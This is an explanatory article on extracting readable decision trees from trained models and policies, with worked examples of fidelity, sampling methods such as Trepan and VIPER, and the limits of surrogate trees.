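# Learning from a trained model through extracted decision trees

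## What an expert can hope to learn from a tree drawn from a trained model

Decision-tree extraction describes a complicated machine-learning model with a short, readable flowchart of questions, called a decision tree. A computer fits the tree to the model's outputs. An expert in the model's subject, such as a physician or a bridge player, then studies the tree, which requires no knowledge of machine learning. The expert may want to check that the model's decisions have a sensible basis, or may hope to find a useful rule that people in the field do not yet know.

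A trained model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, which a computer sets by working through examples. To build a model that predicts diabetes, a hospital might supply the records of several thousand past patients and note who later developed the disease. Training adjusts the numbers until the function's outputs match those notes reasonably well, and the hospital can then feed in a new patient's record. Other models learn by trial and error which action to take in each situation, such as which way to push a cart to keep a pole upright on it. Researchers call such a rule a policy.

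Looking directly at a trained model's numbers does not help an expert much. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, explained why for neural networks, which are made of layers of simple units joined by weighted connections. Even the typical networks of his day had hundreds or thousands of adjustable numbers. The units combine several inputs, so the effect of a patient's age on the answer may depend on weight and cholesterol. A concept that would be meaningful to a doctor is often spread across many units. A random forest, another common kind of model, consists of ordinary decision trees, but hundreds of them may vote on each answer, too many for anyone to follow.

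### How to read a decision tree

A single small tree is much easier. This invented one sorts patients into high and low risk of diabetes with four questions.

1. Is the patient 50 or older? If no, go to question 2. If yes, go to question 3.
2. Is the patient's body mass index (weight relative to height) above 35? If yes, high risk. If no, low risk.
3. Does the patient have high cholesterol? If no, low risk. If yes, go to question 4.
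4. Does the patient take blood-pressure tablets? If yes, low risk. If no, high risk.

The reader starts at question 1, the root, and follows the answers to a verdict, called a leaf. A man of 43 with a body mass index of 31 goes from question 1 to question 2 and comes out as low risk. A woman of 62 with high cholesterol who takes blood-pressure tablets goes through questions 1, 3 and 4 and also comes out as low risk. Neither her weight nor his cholesterol affects their results.

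Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* that each path from root to leaf amounts to an if-then rule. The woman's rule is that if the patient is 50 or older, has high cholesterol and takes blood-pressure tablets, then the risk is low. The tree has five leaves, so it contains five rules, and exactly one of them applies to each patient.

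A physician would probably accept the first three questions but find the fourth odd. High blood pressure and diabetes tend to occur in the same people, so one would expect the tablets to be associated with higher risk, if they are associated with risk at all.

### Fitting the tree to answers instead of outcomes

A computer normally builds a decision tree from records with known outcomes, such as whether each patient developed diabetes. It looks for the question that best separates the patients who did from those who did not, splits the records by the answer, and repeats the search within each group. Extraction follows the same general procedure but replaces the outcomes with the trained model's predictions. If the model predicted "high risk" for a patient who stayed healthy, extraction still treats "high risk" as the correct answer for that patient.

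The trained model is then called the target model, and the result is called an extracted tree, or surrogate. *Annexe 3* of the guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the United Kingdom's data protection regulator, describes a surrogate as a simpler model, often a decision tree or a list of rules, built from the data and predictions of an opaque system. Because the target model can make a prediction for any record, including an invented one, extraction algorithms can also use records other than those of the hospital's patients.

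On some problems a complicated model predicts better than a tree grown from the real outcomes, and a tree fitted to the model's answers can keep part of that advantage. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, tested this on 303 heart-disease records. Their neural networks classified 84.5% of the test cases correctly, compared with 81.8% for trees extracted from the networks with their own program, Trepan, and 71.0% for trees grown directly from the records with C4.5, a standard algorithm. The order was the same on their three other data sets, though the gaps were smaller, and on one of them the difference between the two kinds of tree was not statistically significant.

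Those percentages are accuracy: how often a tree or model gives the answer that is true in the world. Craven and Shavlik also measured fidelity, which is how often the extracted tree gives the same answer as the target model on a stated set of inputs. For heart disease it was 94.1%. Suppose there are *N* test patients, and write *xᵢ* for the record of patient *i*, *yᵢ* for the true outcome, *f* for the target model and *T* for the tree. Then

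accuracy of the tree = (number of patients for whom *T*(*xᵢ*) = *yᵢ*) / *N*

fidelity of the tree = (number of patients for whom *T*(*xᵢ*) = *f*(*xᵢ*)) / *N*

The true outcome does not appear in the second formula, so a tree can have high fidelity to a poor model:

- The model is right about 60 patients out of 100.
- The tree gives the model's answer for 95 of the same 100.

The tree's 95% fidelity means only that it agrees with the model on 95 of the 100 patients. The model is correct for 60 patients, so the tree must be correct for between 55 and 65, while tossing a coin would get about 50 right. In general, the tree's accuracy can differ from the model's by at most the share of cases on which they disagree.

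This also happens with real data. In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) scored their models by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both false alarms and missed cases. On a set of 97 prostate-cancer records, their random forest scored 0.749 against the true answers, while the extracted tree scored 0.900 against the forest. A physician examined a tree extracted from their diabetes-risk forest, which scored only 0.24 against the true answers. A faithful tree describes such a model well, and that may be just what someone needs to decide whether to use the model, but someone who wants to learn about diabetes has much less reason to rely on the tree.

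A single fidelity figure also doesn't show where the tree and the model disagree. If eight of the 100 patients in the example reach the blood-pressure question, and all five disagreements are among them, the tree misdescribes the model for most of that branch, which is the one a physician would most like to ask about.

### Where the idea came from

Researchers were extracting if-then rules from neural networks by the late 1980s; the earliest work that Craven and Shavlik list is a medical diagnosis system from 1988. Many of the early methods worked only with a particular network design or training procedure. Trepan, which Craven described in his 1996 thesis, needed only to query the model, and he applied it even to a network that had learned to control elevators by trial and error. In the same year, the statisticians Breiman and Shang proposed "born-again trees", single trees fitted to the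 output of a larger model. *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (2020) reused the name for a method that finds the smallest single tree that behaves exactly like a given forest. Interest in extracting trees from policies grew once neural networks became good at control problems. The VIPER algorithm, introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), turns a neural-network policy into a tree, mainly so that a computer can check the tree for safety and similar properties. Its trees were about ten times smaller than those from an earlier imitation method, although *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) argues that they still do not strike the best balance between size and performance.

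### Checking the model and learning from it

Craven gave several reasons for wanting a readable model, and the first two on his list were validation and discovery. Validation is the expert's judgement, from the tree, of whether the target model decides on sensible grounds. Craven thought it especially important in fields such as medical diagnosis, where the system occupies a position of trust. Discovery is the expert's learning, from the tree, of a true and useful rule that he or she did not know. A model may pick up a relationship whose importance nobody had recognised, and if the model is readable, people can examine the relationship and use it. (Donald Michie, an early machine-learning researcher, had gone further in the 1980s and proposed judging a learning system partly by whether its output makes people better at the task.)

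It is hard to validate a model and discover something new from it in a single reading of one tree, because the two purposes require the expert to use prior knowledge in opposite ways. In validation, that knowledge is the standard for judging the model. A physician who sees questions about age, weight and cholesterol recognises them as risk factors and grows more confident in the model. Discovery requires the physician to accept something that differs from what he or she believed. A tree that matches the physician's beliefs at every branch is reassuring but teaches nothing new about diabetes.

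*Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) makes almost the same distinction, between auditing a model and using it for scientific inference. An auditor is sceptical and compares the model with known facts or with norms it should meet, while a scientist who hopes to learn from the model has to trust it to some extent. They also care about different things. For example, an auditor might care a good deal about how the model treats combinations of features that no real patient has, but this is no use to someone studying the disease.

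When a branch surprises the physician, as the one about blood-pressure tablets does, either the model or the physician is wrong, and the tree can't show which. A physician who dismisses every surprising branch will catch many bad models but never discover anything, while one who believes them all will eventually accept something false and may act on it.

*Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* recommends several rounds of auditing and improvement before anyone draws scientific conclusions from a model. This seems right, but passing the audit provides limited reassurance. The patterns for age, weight and cholesterol are strong and familiar, and any model worth studying should find them. Finding them is some evidence that the model is competent, but it is weak evidence that the model is right about the tablets, because a fault confined to the records of patients who take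 tablets would leave the other three questions looking sensible.

### From the world to the reader

The physician is several steps removed from the disease. A hospital records part of what happens to patients, a training procedure turns those data into a model, an extraction algorithm turns the model into a tree, and the physician reads the tree. An error at any of these steps could explain the odd fourth question.

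The records may be at fault. Suppose the hospital's blood-pressure clinic keeps its own files, and the diabetes its doctors diagnose never reaches the main database. Patients on blood-pressure tablets then look healthier than they are, and this error can reach the tree even if every later step works perfectly. If a policy was trained in a simulator, the simulator's errors can reach the tree in the same way.

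A model trained on good data can still rely on the wrong features. Guidotti and colleagues describe an image classifier, trained to tell wolves from huskies, that identified wolves by the snow in the background. Páez stresses in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* that most models of this kind use correlations that help prediction, whether or not they reflect causes. In a small data set, the link between tablets and low risk could be due to chance.

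Extracting the tree also loses detail, because four questions replace the model's thousands of numbers. For example, the model may give a low risk only to patients on tablets whose blood sugar is also normal, but the tree had no room for a fifth question. Páez calls surrogates models of models, since they describe another model and not a phenomenon in the world. He also warns that trees are very sensitive to small changes in the training data, because a different question near the top alters everything beneath it. A second extraction might therefore produce a tree that does not mention tablets. Stability is the term for how far the tree stays the same when someone repeats the extraction with fresh samples or slightly different data.

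Finally, a reader can misread a correct tree, for example by forgetting that the fourth question concerns only patients aged 50 or older with high cholesterol. Páez notes that such a surrogate works only if the user recognises its inputs, which rules out many models from the start. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) observes that one can always trace the rules behind an action in VIPER's trees, but that people cannot do the computation themselves when the tree is deep.

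An artefact is a pattern that comes from the data, the model, the simulator or the extraction rather than from the process the expert cares about. To find out whether the fourth question is an artefact, it helps to separate the claims that a reader might base on it. The first is that the tree gives a low risk to older patients with high cholesterol who take tablets, which anyone can confirm by looking at the tree. The second is that the target model does the same, which someone can check by running the model on many such patients and counting how many get a low risk. The third is that such patients really develop diabetes less often, and checking this requires reliable records of what happened to them, preferably from another hospital. Even if the records confirmed it, they would not show that the tablets protect anyone. To show that, researchers would need to compare similar patients who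 did and did not receive the tablets, ideally in a randomised trial.

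## How a decision tree is extracted

Ordinary tree learning runs short of data quickly. Each question divides the records that reach it between two branches, so fewer records remain for choosing the next question. Bastani and colleagues trained their diabetes forest on 404 patients. If every question split its patients evenly, a node five levels below the root would hold about 13 of them. The algorithm would then have to use those 13 patients to choose which of 384 features to ask about next. These features included diagnosis codes, medications and demographic details.

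With so few patients and so many features, some questions will look good by coincidence. Suppose all 384 features were coin tosses with no connection to diabetes. On average, eight or nine of them would still sort at least 11 of the 13 patients correctly, including features that get at least 11 wrong, because a tree can swap its branches. The algorithm would choose one of these, and the physician could not tell it from a real risk factor.

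When the labels are real outcomes, getting more data requires more patients, and it may take years to find out which of them develop diabetes. Extraction avoids this wait because the target model can label as many invented patients as the algorithm needs.

### Trepan and born-again trees

According to Guidotti and colleagues, Craven and Shavlik's Trepan was the first method to approximate a neural network with a single tree. Trepan uses the network as an oracle, this literature's term for anything that returns a label for whatever input an algorithm submits.

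1. Estimate from the training records how the values of each feature are distributed.
2. At the current node, count the training records that reach it. If there are too few, draw artificial records that satisfy all the conditions on the path from the root, until the total reaches a set minimum.
3. Have the network label every record, real or artificial.
4. Choose the question that best separates the labels. Trepan also allows questions of the form "do at least two of these three conditions hold?"
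5. Move on to the node where a further question is likely to help most.

For the last step, Trepan gives each unexpanded node a priority:

priority = (share of inputs that reach the node) × (1 − fidelity at the node)

A node that receives 40% of inputs and matches the network on 95% of them has a priority of 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02. A node that receives 10% of inputs and matches the network on 70% of them has a priority of 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, so Trepan expands it first. A user who stops the program early gets a tree that has already addressed the largest disagreements with the network.

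The artificial records are only as realistic as the distributions in the first step. Trepan models each feature separately, so it can produce a record of a 20-year-old with the medical history of an 80-year-old. It reduces this problem by re-estimating the distributions at each node from the training records that reach it, but few records reach the nodes deep in the tree.

Breiman and Shang's born-again trees also learn from artificial records labeled by the larger model. According to Bastani and colleagues, the method collects records for a deep node by rejection sampling, which means drawing from the whole population and discarding every record that doesn't reach that node. If each question splits the population evenly, only one record in 1,024 reaches a given node ten levels down, so collecting 1,000 usable records takes about a million draws. The 2020 method also called born-again needs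 no samples because it works directly with the thresholds inside a forest's trees, but it only works on models made of trees.

### Drawing samples inside a branch

The algorithm of Bastani, Kim and Bastani draws records that are certain to reach the node. It first models the training inputs as a mixture of axis-aligned Gaussians, which is a set of groups in which each feature follows its own bell curve (a normal distribution), independently of the others. A standard procedure, expectation maximisation, finds the groups' sizes, means and spreads.

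Suppose the mixture for a hospital has two groups. The younger group contains 60% of the patients and has a mean age of 35, the older group contains 40% and has a mean age of 65, and both have a standard deviation of 10 years. The algorithm needs patients for a node that only people over 50 can reach. About 6.7% of the younger group and 93.3% of the older group qualify, or 0.6 × 0.067 = 0.04 and 0.4 × 0.933 = 0.37 of all patients. The algorithm therefore picks the younger group about one time in ten and the older group otherwise. It then draws an age from the part of that group's bell curve above 50 and the other features from their own curves, so it never has to discard a patient for being 50 or younger.

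In general, the questions on the path to a node confine each feature *i* to a range from *sᵢ* to *tᵢ* (either end may be infinite). If group *j* has share *φⱼ*, means *μⱼᵢ* and standard deviations *σⱼᵢ*, the algorithm picks it with probability proportional to

*φⱼ* × ∏ᵢ [ Φ((*tᵢ* − *μⱼᵢ*)/*σⱼᵢ*) − Φ((*sᵢ* − *μⱼᵢ*)/*σⱼᵢ*) ]

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. The product is the chance that a random member of the group satisfies every condition on the path.

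The rest of the algorithm resembles CART, a standard method for growing trees.

1. Start with a single leaf that carries the model's most common answer.
2. For each leaf, draw *n* inputs that satisfy the conditions on its path, and label them with the model. Bastani and colleagues used 1,000 inputs for diabetes and 200 for the task of balancing a pole on a cart.
3. For each leaf, consider every question of the form "is feature *i* at most *t*?" and find the one with the largest gain, which measures how much better the question separates the model's answers.
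4. Split the leaf whose best question has the highest gain of all. Label each of the two new leaves with the model's more common answer there.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the tree reaches the chosen size or no question has any gain.

### One split worked by hand

The gain depends on Gini impurity, which is zero when the model gives the same answer to every input at a node and largest when the answers are evenly mixed. If *p₁*, *p₂* and so on are the shares of the different answers, then

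impurity = 1 − (*p₁*² + *p₂*² + …)

Suppose the algorithm draws 100 patients at the root, and the model labels 40 of them high risk and 60 low risk. The impurity is 1 − (0.4² + 0.6²) = 0.48. Now try the question "is the patient 50 or older?", and suppose it sends 50 patients each way:

| | Patients | High risk according to the model | Impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the split | 100 | 40 | 0.48 |
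| Under 50 | 50 | 5 | 1 − (0.1² + 0.9²) = 0.18 |
| 50 or older | 50 | 35 | 1 − (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.42 |

Half the patients are on each side, so the average impurity after the split is 0.5 × 0.18 + 0.5 × 0.42 = 0.30. The gain is 0.48 − 0.30 = 0.18.

Splitting on cholesterol might put 18 high-risk patients among the 60 with normal levels and 22 among the 40 with high levels. Those groups have impurities of 0.42 and 0.495, with a weighted average of 0.6 × 0.42 + 0.4 × 0.495 = 0.45. The gain is only 0.03, so the algorithm splits on age instead.

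Lower in the tree, the algorithm also multiplies each gain by the probability that an input reaches the node. A gain of 0.18 at a node that 10% of patients reach counts as 0.018. A gain of 0.05 at a node that half of them reach counts as 0.025, so the algorithm splits that node first.

The labels come from the model, so the age question would have scored highest by the same margin even if the model were wrong about most of these patients.

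### What the convergence theorem promises

With a finite number of samples, every share in these calculations is an estimate, and a different sample could lead to a different question. Bastani and colleagues proved that this source of error disappears as the samples grow. Let *P* be the mixture distribution, and let *T\** be the exact greedy tree, which is the tree the algorithm would build if it could compute every probability under *P* exactly. The theorem states that for any positive *ε* and *δ*, however small, there is a sample size *n* per node for which the extracted tree *T* satisfies

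Pr[ *T*(*x*) = *T\**(*x*) ] ≥ 1 − *ε* for inputs *x* drawn from *P*

with probability at least 1 − *δ*. The proof assumes that *P* has a continuous, bounded density and produces no values beyond some limit, which requires cutting off the far tails of the bell curves. It also assumes that no two questions tie for best at any node and, for simplicity, that the trees are complete down to a fixed depth.

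The theorem does not give the required *n* and, more importantly, does not guarantee that the exact greedy tree resembles the model. Suppose a model labels patients high risk if they smoke or have high cholesterol but not both, and low risk otherwise. Half of all patients smoke, and half of the smokers and half of the non-smokers have high cholesterol. Asking about either smoking or cholesterol leaves exactly half the patients on each side high risk, so neither question has any gain. The algorithm therefore stops at a single leaf that agrees with the model half the time, although a tree with three questions would reproduce the model perfectly. The theorem rules out such exact ties, but in a less evenly balanced case the gains would still be small, and the algorithm might use up its questions on features that matter less.

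The theorem also concerns agreement on inputs drawn from the mixture. Because features are independent within each group, the mixture may contain combinations of features that no real patient has. A tree can therefore converge on the mixture and still describe the model poorly for real patients.

Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers*, offer a guarantee about the model itself. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a framework for working out how many examples a learner needs. Their algorithm, TrePAC, draws one sample of *m* inputs, labels it with the model and grows a tree. If the tree comes from a set of |*H*| possible trees and disagrees with the model on at most *k* of the sampled inputs, then its fidelity is at least 1 − *ε* with probability at least 1 − *δ*, provided that *m* is at least *k*/*ε* and

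*m* ≥ (1/*ε*) × [ ln( |*H*| × (*k* + 1) × *ε*^(1−*k*) / *δ* ) + *k* ] + *k*

Larger sets of trees need more samples because they are more likely to contain a bad tree that fits the sample by luck. Ozaki and colleagues calculated that, for 80% fidelity with 90% confidence, a tree with three questions and no errors needs 124 samples. Allowing ten errors raises this to 277, and a tree with 18 questions and up to 15 errors needs 546. They assume that some tree in the set matches the model exactly. If none comes close, the algorithm may reach its size limit with more than *k* errors, and then the guarantee doesn't apply.

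They tried TrePAC on four language models from the BERT family, which fill in a missing word. Each sentence gave a birth period, a place and an occupation, and the model had to fill in "she" or "he". Every tree gave a different answer from its model on fewer than 20% of the training sentences, and the rule that a nurse is "she" made up half of the common rules they counted. However, the template allows only 360 sentences. Since their samples had up to 546 sentences, it would have been easier to run the model on all 360 and count how often the tree's answer differed. The experiment shows that the method runs on real models, but the guarantee would be more useful where there are too many possible inputs to list.

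A simpler check is to compare the tree's answers with the model's on 1,000 fresh inputs. This works for any finished tree, however it was built. The measured agreement will be within about four percentage points of the true fidelity, with 95% confidence. Like TrePAC's guarantee, this bound applies only to the distribution the inputs were drawn from.

### How closely the 2017 trees matched their models

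Bastani and colleagues compared their trees with CART trees that learned from the model's labels on the original training inputs alone, so the difference shows roughly the effect of the extra samples. The table combines figures from the main paper with some from a shorter workshop version, *Interpretability via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017), which is the source of the rows for wine origin and cart-pole.

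| Task | Target model | Measure of fidelity | With sampling | CART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | Random forest | F1 | 0.957 | 0.945 |
| Dermatology | Neural network | F1 | 0.997 | 0.964 |
| Prostate cancer | Random forest | F1 | 0.900 | 0.818 |
| Wine origin | Random forest | F1 | 0.938 | 0.890 |
| Student grades | Random forest | Mean squared error (lower is better) | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Mountain car | Policy | Agreement on actions | 81.3% | 78.6% |
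| Cart-pole | Policy | Agreement on actions | 86.8% | 83.8% |

Sampling helped in all 12 comparisons in the main paper, though often only slightly. The gap was larger for prostate cancer, where CART had the least data, only 97 records. On the diabetes and cart-pole tasks, the trees also matched their models better than born-again trees did at every size tested. The data sets are small and old, so these results are best treated as early evidence that sampling inside a branch is worthwhile.

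The two trees in the cart-pole row, each with 31 nodes, were only three percentage points apart in how often they chose the policy's action, but they differed much more in how well they controlled the cart. When Bastani and colleagues tested this, the tree with extra samples earned an average reward of 190.0, close to the policy's 200.0, while the CART tree earned 35.6.

### Why copying actions is not enough for a policy

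A policy's action helps determine the next situation, or state, whereas a diabetes model's answer about one patient does not affect who comes in next. If a tree pushes the cart the wrong way, the pole leans further than it ever did under the original policy. A tree trained only on the policy's own runs had no examples in its training data of what to do there, so it is likely to make another mistake and tip the pole even further.

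Small error rates can therefore have large effects. If the tree has a 1% chance of making an unrecoverable mistake at each step of a 200-step task, it completes the task only 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 13% of the time, even though its fidelity on the policy's own states would still be about 99%.

The VIPER algorithm collects examples from the states that the tree reaches. In the first round, it records the target policy's states and actions and fits a tree to them. In each later round, the latest tree controls the system, and VIPER records the action the target policy would have taken in each state the tree visits. It adds these examples to the earlier ones and fits a new tree to all of them. In a pole-balancing task, for example, if an early tree lets the pole lean too far, the next tree is trained on examples of how the policy would correct the lean. After the last round, VIPER tests the trees and keeps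 the best.

This much comes from an older imitation method called DAgger. VIPER's own contribution is to give more weight to states where a mistake would be expensive. The justification is a result known as the performance-difference lemma. Write π for the target policy and *T* for the tree, and suppose the task lasts *H* steps. Define

- *Vₜ*(*s*) as the total reward to expect from state *s* at step *t* onwards if π chooses every action
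- *Qₜ*(*s*, *a*) as the same total if the next action is *a* and π chooses all the later ones
- *J*(π) and *J*(*T*) as the expected total rewards when the policy or the tree controls the whole run.

Then

*J*(π) − *J*(*T*) = the sum, over steps *t* = 0 to *H* − 1, of E[ *Vₜ*(*sₜ*) − *Qₜ*(*sₜ*, *T*(*sₜ*)) ]

where E stands for the average over states *sₜ* from the tree's own runs.

To see why, suppose the tree controls the first few steps of a run and then hands over to the policy. If the tree hands over immediately, the expected reward is *J*(π). If it never hands over, the expected reward is *J*(*T*). Each term in the sum is the reward lost by delaying the handover by one step, so the terms add up to the difference between *J*(π) and *J*(*T*). When the tree chooses the policy's action, the loss at that step is zero. In a task of 200 steps, a total loss of 10, like that of the better cart-pole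 tree, averages 0.05 per step.

The lemma shows why agreement is a poor guide to reward. Fidelity counts every disagreement equally, usually on states from the policy's runs, whereas the lost reward depends on how much each disagreement costs in the states that the tree reaches. Ideally, the tree would minimise that cost directly. Ordinary tree-learning programs need a fixed weight for each example, however, and the actual cost depends on which action the tree will choose. VIPER uses the cost of the worst possible action instead:

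*w*(*s*) = *V*(*s*) − min over *a* of *Q*(*s*, *a*)

It then draws a new training set from the collected examples, choosing each state with probability proportional to *w*(*s*), and fits an ordinary tree to that set.

Suppose the pole is nearly upright, and the expected reward is 150 if the policy chooses the next push and 149.5 if the push goes the wrong way. The weight is the difference, 0.5. In another state the pole is close to falling and the expected rewards are 120 and 2, so the weight is 118. VIPER draws the second state 236 times as often as the first, so the tree uses its questions mainly to get that push right. With only two possible actions, the weight equals the expected reward lost by a mistake. With more actions, it is an upper limit on that loss, since the tree's mistake may not be the worst one.

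VIPER requires more access to the target than Trepan does, because it needs the *Q* values as well as the actions. Some training methods produce these values as a by-product, but for others someone must estimate them. Because of the weighting, the tree may differ from the policy quite often in states where the choice of action has little effect on reward. A domain expert who studies those branches could therefore learn behavior that the policy does not follow.

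### Pruning a policy tree

Even a good policy tree may be far too large to read. One remedy is to prune it by replacing parts of the tree with single leaves. DecText, an early extraction program described by Guidotti and colleagues, worked upwards from the bottom of the tree. It tried replacing each question with a leaf and kept the change if fidelity to the neural network improved.

In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) prune trees according to reward. They first fitted trees with up to 1,024 leaves to examples generated from trained neural-network policies. On several simple control tasks, the trees did about as well as the networks. The cart-pole tree, for instance, averaged 488 against the network's 500. The trees did much worse on two simulated walking and running tasks, scoring 1,815 against 3,917 on one and 5,023 against 8,898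 on the other.

The pruning method runs the tree, counts how often the system passes through each node, and tries removing the least-visited nodes in batches. A rarely visited node can still be vital, such as one used to catch a falling pole, so the method runs the pruned tree again and checks its reward. If the reward has dropped too far, the method splits the batch in half and tries removing each half separately.

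The minimum acceptable reward depends on the previous tree's reward. Suppose the original tree earns 200, the user allows a loss of 5% of that (10 points) per step, and no tree may earn less than 140. The first pruned tree must earn at least 190. If it earns exactly 190, the next one needs only 180, and the minimum can keep falling this way until it reaches 140. The total loss can therefore be large even when the limit per step is tight.

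For a version of the Lunar Lander game, in which the policy has to land a spacecraft gently, the results were uneven:

| Leaves | Average reward | Share of the network's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 89.8% |
| 126 | 163.5 | 62.1% |
| 121 | 136.8 | 51.9% |
| 32 | 206.4 | 78.4% |
| 31 | 168.2 | 63.9% |

The 32-leaf tree is about a thirtieth of the original size and keeps most of the reward, but Ringer and Tokic report a spread of 91 points either side of its average, and more than 150 for some of the other trees. The best of many noisy scores tends to be a lucky one, so the 32-leaf tree should be tested again on fresh runs. The paper, which was still under revision in 2026, also measured readability only by the number of leaves and did not ask people to read the trees.

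Pruning for reward makes sense if the tree will replace the network. It is riskier if an expert wants to learn what the network does, because the method never checks whether the pruned tree still takes the same actions as the network. Even before pruning, the tree for another version of Lunar Lander earned a reward of 233, against the network's 149. Ringer and Tokic suggest that the network may have overfitted and that the simpler tree generalised better. If so, the tree is an unreliable guide to the network's behaviour, even though it performs better.

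### Trees for video games with many actions

Cart-pole has four input features and two actions. Some Atari games have up to 18 actions, and their input is a stack of screen images, for which a tree of tests on single pixels would not be useful. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026) uses a neural network to reduce the images to 16 numbers and extends an earlier method, SILVER, to build trees from those numbers.

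Their method uses Shapley values, a game-theory technique for dividing credit among contributors, to calculate how much each of the 16 numbers contributed to the policy's choice in each state. It sorts the states into as many clusters as there are actions, then looks for a state on the border between each pair of clusters. It labels these border states with the actions the policy would take there and fits the tree to them. The game Ms. Pac-Man has nine actions and therefore 36 pairs, while Road Runner has 18 actions and 153 pairs. Fitting a tree with 16 features to 36 examples recreates the shortage of data that Trepan was designed to avoid, even though the policy could have labelled thousands more.

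In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) dropped this selection and fitted the trees to every state the policy visited in 1,000 games. They tested policies trained with three standard algorithms, PPO, DQN and A2C. For comparison, they also fitted logistic regression, which scores each action by adding up weighted features. The table shows each surrogate's reward as a percentage of the original policy's.

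| Game and training algorithm | Decision tree | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, PPO | about 100% | 74.1% |
| Ms. Pac-Man, DQN | about 100% | 87.1% |
| Road Runner, PPO | 102.7% | 107.0% |
| Road Runner, DQN | 98.9% | 90.5% |
| Lunar Lander, PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% |
| Lunar Lander, A2C | 55.0% | 44.9% |
| Lunar Lander, DQN | 45.6% | 198.4% |

The table leaves out A2C on the two Atari games because that policy took the same action throughout, which any surrogate can copy. The other Atari results are good, given that the trees learned only from the policy's own runs. Lunar Lander was harder, perhaps because a small steering error early in the descent can end in a crash.

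In the last row, the surrogate with higher fidelity earned less reward. The tree chose the DQN policy's action in 78.0% of states but earned less than half the policy's reward, while logistic regression agreed in only 73.0% of states but earned almost twice the policy's reward. Qian and colleagues conclude that reward should be the main measure and fidelity a secondary check. This is right for someone choosing a controller, but an expert who wants to know how the DQN policy flies should be wary of both surrogates, since they disagree with it in 22.0% and 27.0% of states.

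The Atari trees are also hard to interpret because their features are outputs of the image network, and nobody has worked out what they represent. One path through the Ms. Pac-Man tree tests whether feature 13 is at most 0.81, whether feature 7 is at most 1.97, and whether feature 11 is at most 20.08, before selecting action 7. A skilled player could follow this path and still not know whether the policy was avoiding a ghost or heading for a piece of fruit. Lunar Lander's features are easier to understand because they are familiar quantities such as speed and angle. Qian and Zhao acknowledge the problem with the Atari features and propose using models trained on both images and text to produce features with recognisable meanings.

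## Theory and simulation on how far the tree can stand in for the model

A hospital that extracts a decision tree from its diabetes model can evaluate the tree before any physician reads it. A short proof gives an upper limit on the number of errors the tree can make, and running the model on more cases shows where the two disagree. Repeating the extraction shows how much of the tree is due to chance.

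### A limit on the tree's errors

The tree's error rate in the world is at most its rate of disagreement with the model plus the model's own error rate. To see why, take any patient for whom the tree is wrong. If the model gave the same answer as the tree, the model is wrong about this patient too. If the model gave a different answer, the patient is one of the disagreements. Every error of the tree is therefore an error of the model or a disagreement with it, so

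Pr[ *T*(*x*) ≠ *y* ] ≤ Pr[ *T*(*x*) ≠ *f*(*x*) ] + Pr[ *f*(*x*) ≠ *y* ]

Swapping the tree and the model in the argument also gives a lower limit on the tree's accuracy. So the earlier tree, which had 95% fidelity to a model that was correct for 60 of every 100 patients, had to be correct for between 55 and 65. Where a tree falls in such a range depends on whether it disagrees with the model mostly on cases the model gets right or mostly on cases it gets wrong.

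All the rates must come from the same population, so a hospital can't add a disagreement rate for invented patients to an error rate for real ones. The bound is also of little use when the model is poor. For example, the diabetes forest of Bastani and colleagues had an F1 of 0.24, which means it made about six errors for every patient it correctly labelled high risk.

A similar bound holds for numerical predictions, such as a patient's medical costs, with the root-mean-square error (a measure of typical error) in place of the error rate. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) shows how much accuracy a faithful surrogate can lose. Eshbaugh trained a neural network to predict insurance costs, then fitted a linear model, which adds up weighted features, to the network's predictions. This surrogate had an R² of 0.92 against the network's predictions, where 1 is a perfect match, but only 0.67 against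 the real costs. The network scored 0.87 against the real costs, and a linear model fitted directly to them scored 0.78. Under the bound, the surrogate's score against the real costs could have been as low as about 0.59, if the network's predictions vary roughly as much as the real costs do.

This comparison favours the direct model, because both simple models are linear and Eshbaugh fitted only the direct one to the real costs. Extracted trees can beat directly grown ones, as Craven and Shavlik's did on heart disease. Still, we cannot tell from a fidelity of 0.92 whether the surrogate has kept what made the network better than a simple model.

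### Where the disagreements fall

Average fidelity can be high even when the tree misdescribes the model for every member of a group. Suppose the tree matches the model on 950 of 1,000 patients, and 40 of the 1,000 have kidney disease. The 50 disagreements could include all 40 of these patients and only 10 of the other 960. Fidelity would then be 95% overall, about 99% for patients without kidney disease and zero for patients with it.

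If the tree disagrees with the model on a share *d* of all cases, it may disagree on up to *d*/*s* (capped at 100%) of a group that makes up a share *s* of cases. For example, if the overall disagreement rate is 5%, the rate could be 25% in a group that makes up a fifth of patients.

Small groups are at particular risk because both Trepan and the algorithm of Bastani and colleagues give low priority to parts of the tree that few inputs reach. A small tree may therefore leave out a question that would correct its answers for 4% of patients.

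*ReasonX* (2026) gives each leaf its own fidelity, the estimated probability that the model gives the same answer as the leaf for a case that reaches it. This would expose the problem if the kidney patients all ended up in one leaf. But if the tree has no question about kidney disease, they may be spread across many leaves, each with a fidelity of about 95%.

Measuring fidelity separately for any group the physician cares about is therefore worthwhile, whether or not the group appears in the tree. If the tree and the model agree on all of 40 randomly chosen records from a group, the 95% upper confidence limit on their true disagreement rate is still 7%. If they agree on all 1,000 of a larger random sample, the limit falls to 0.3%.

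### Which inputs to compare

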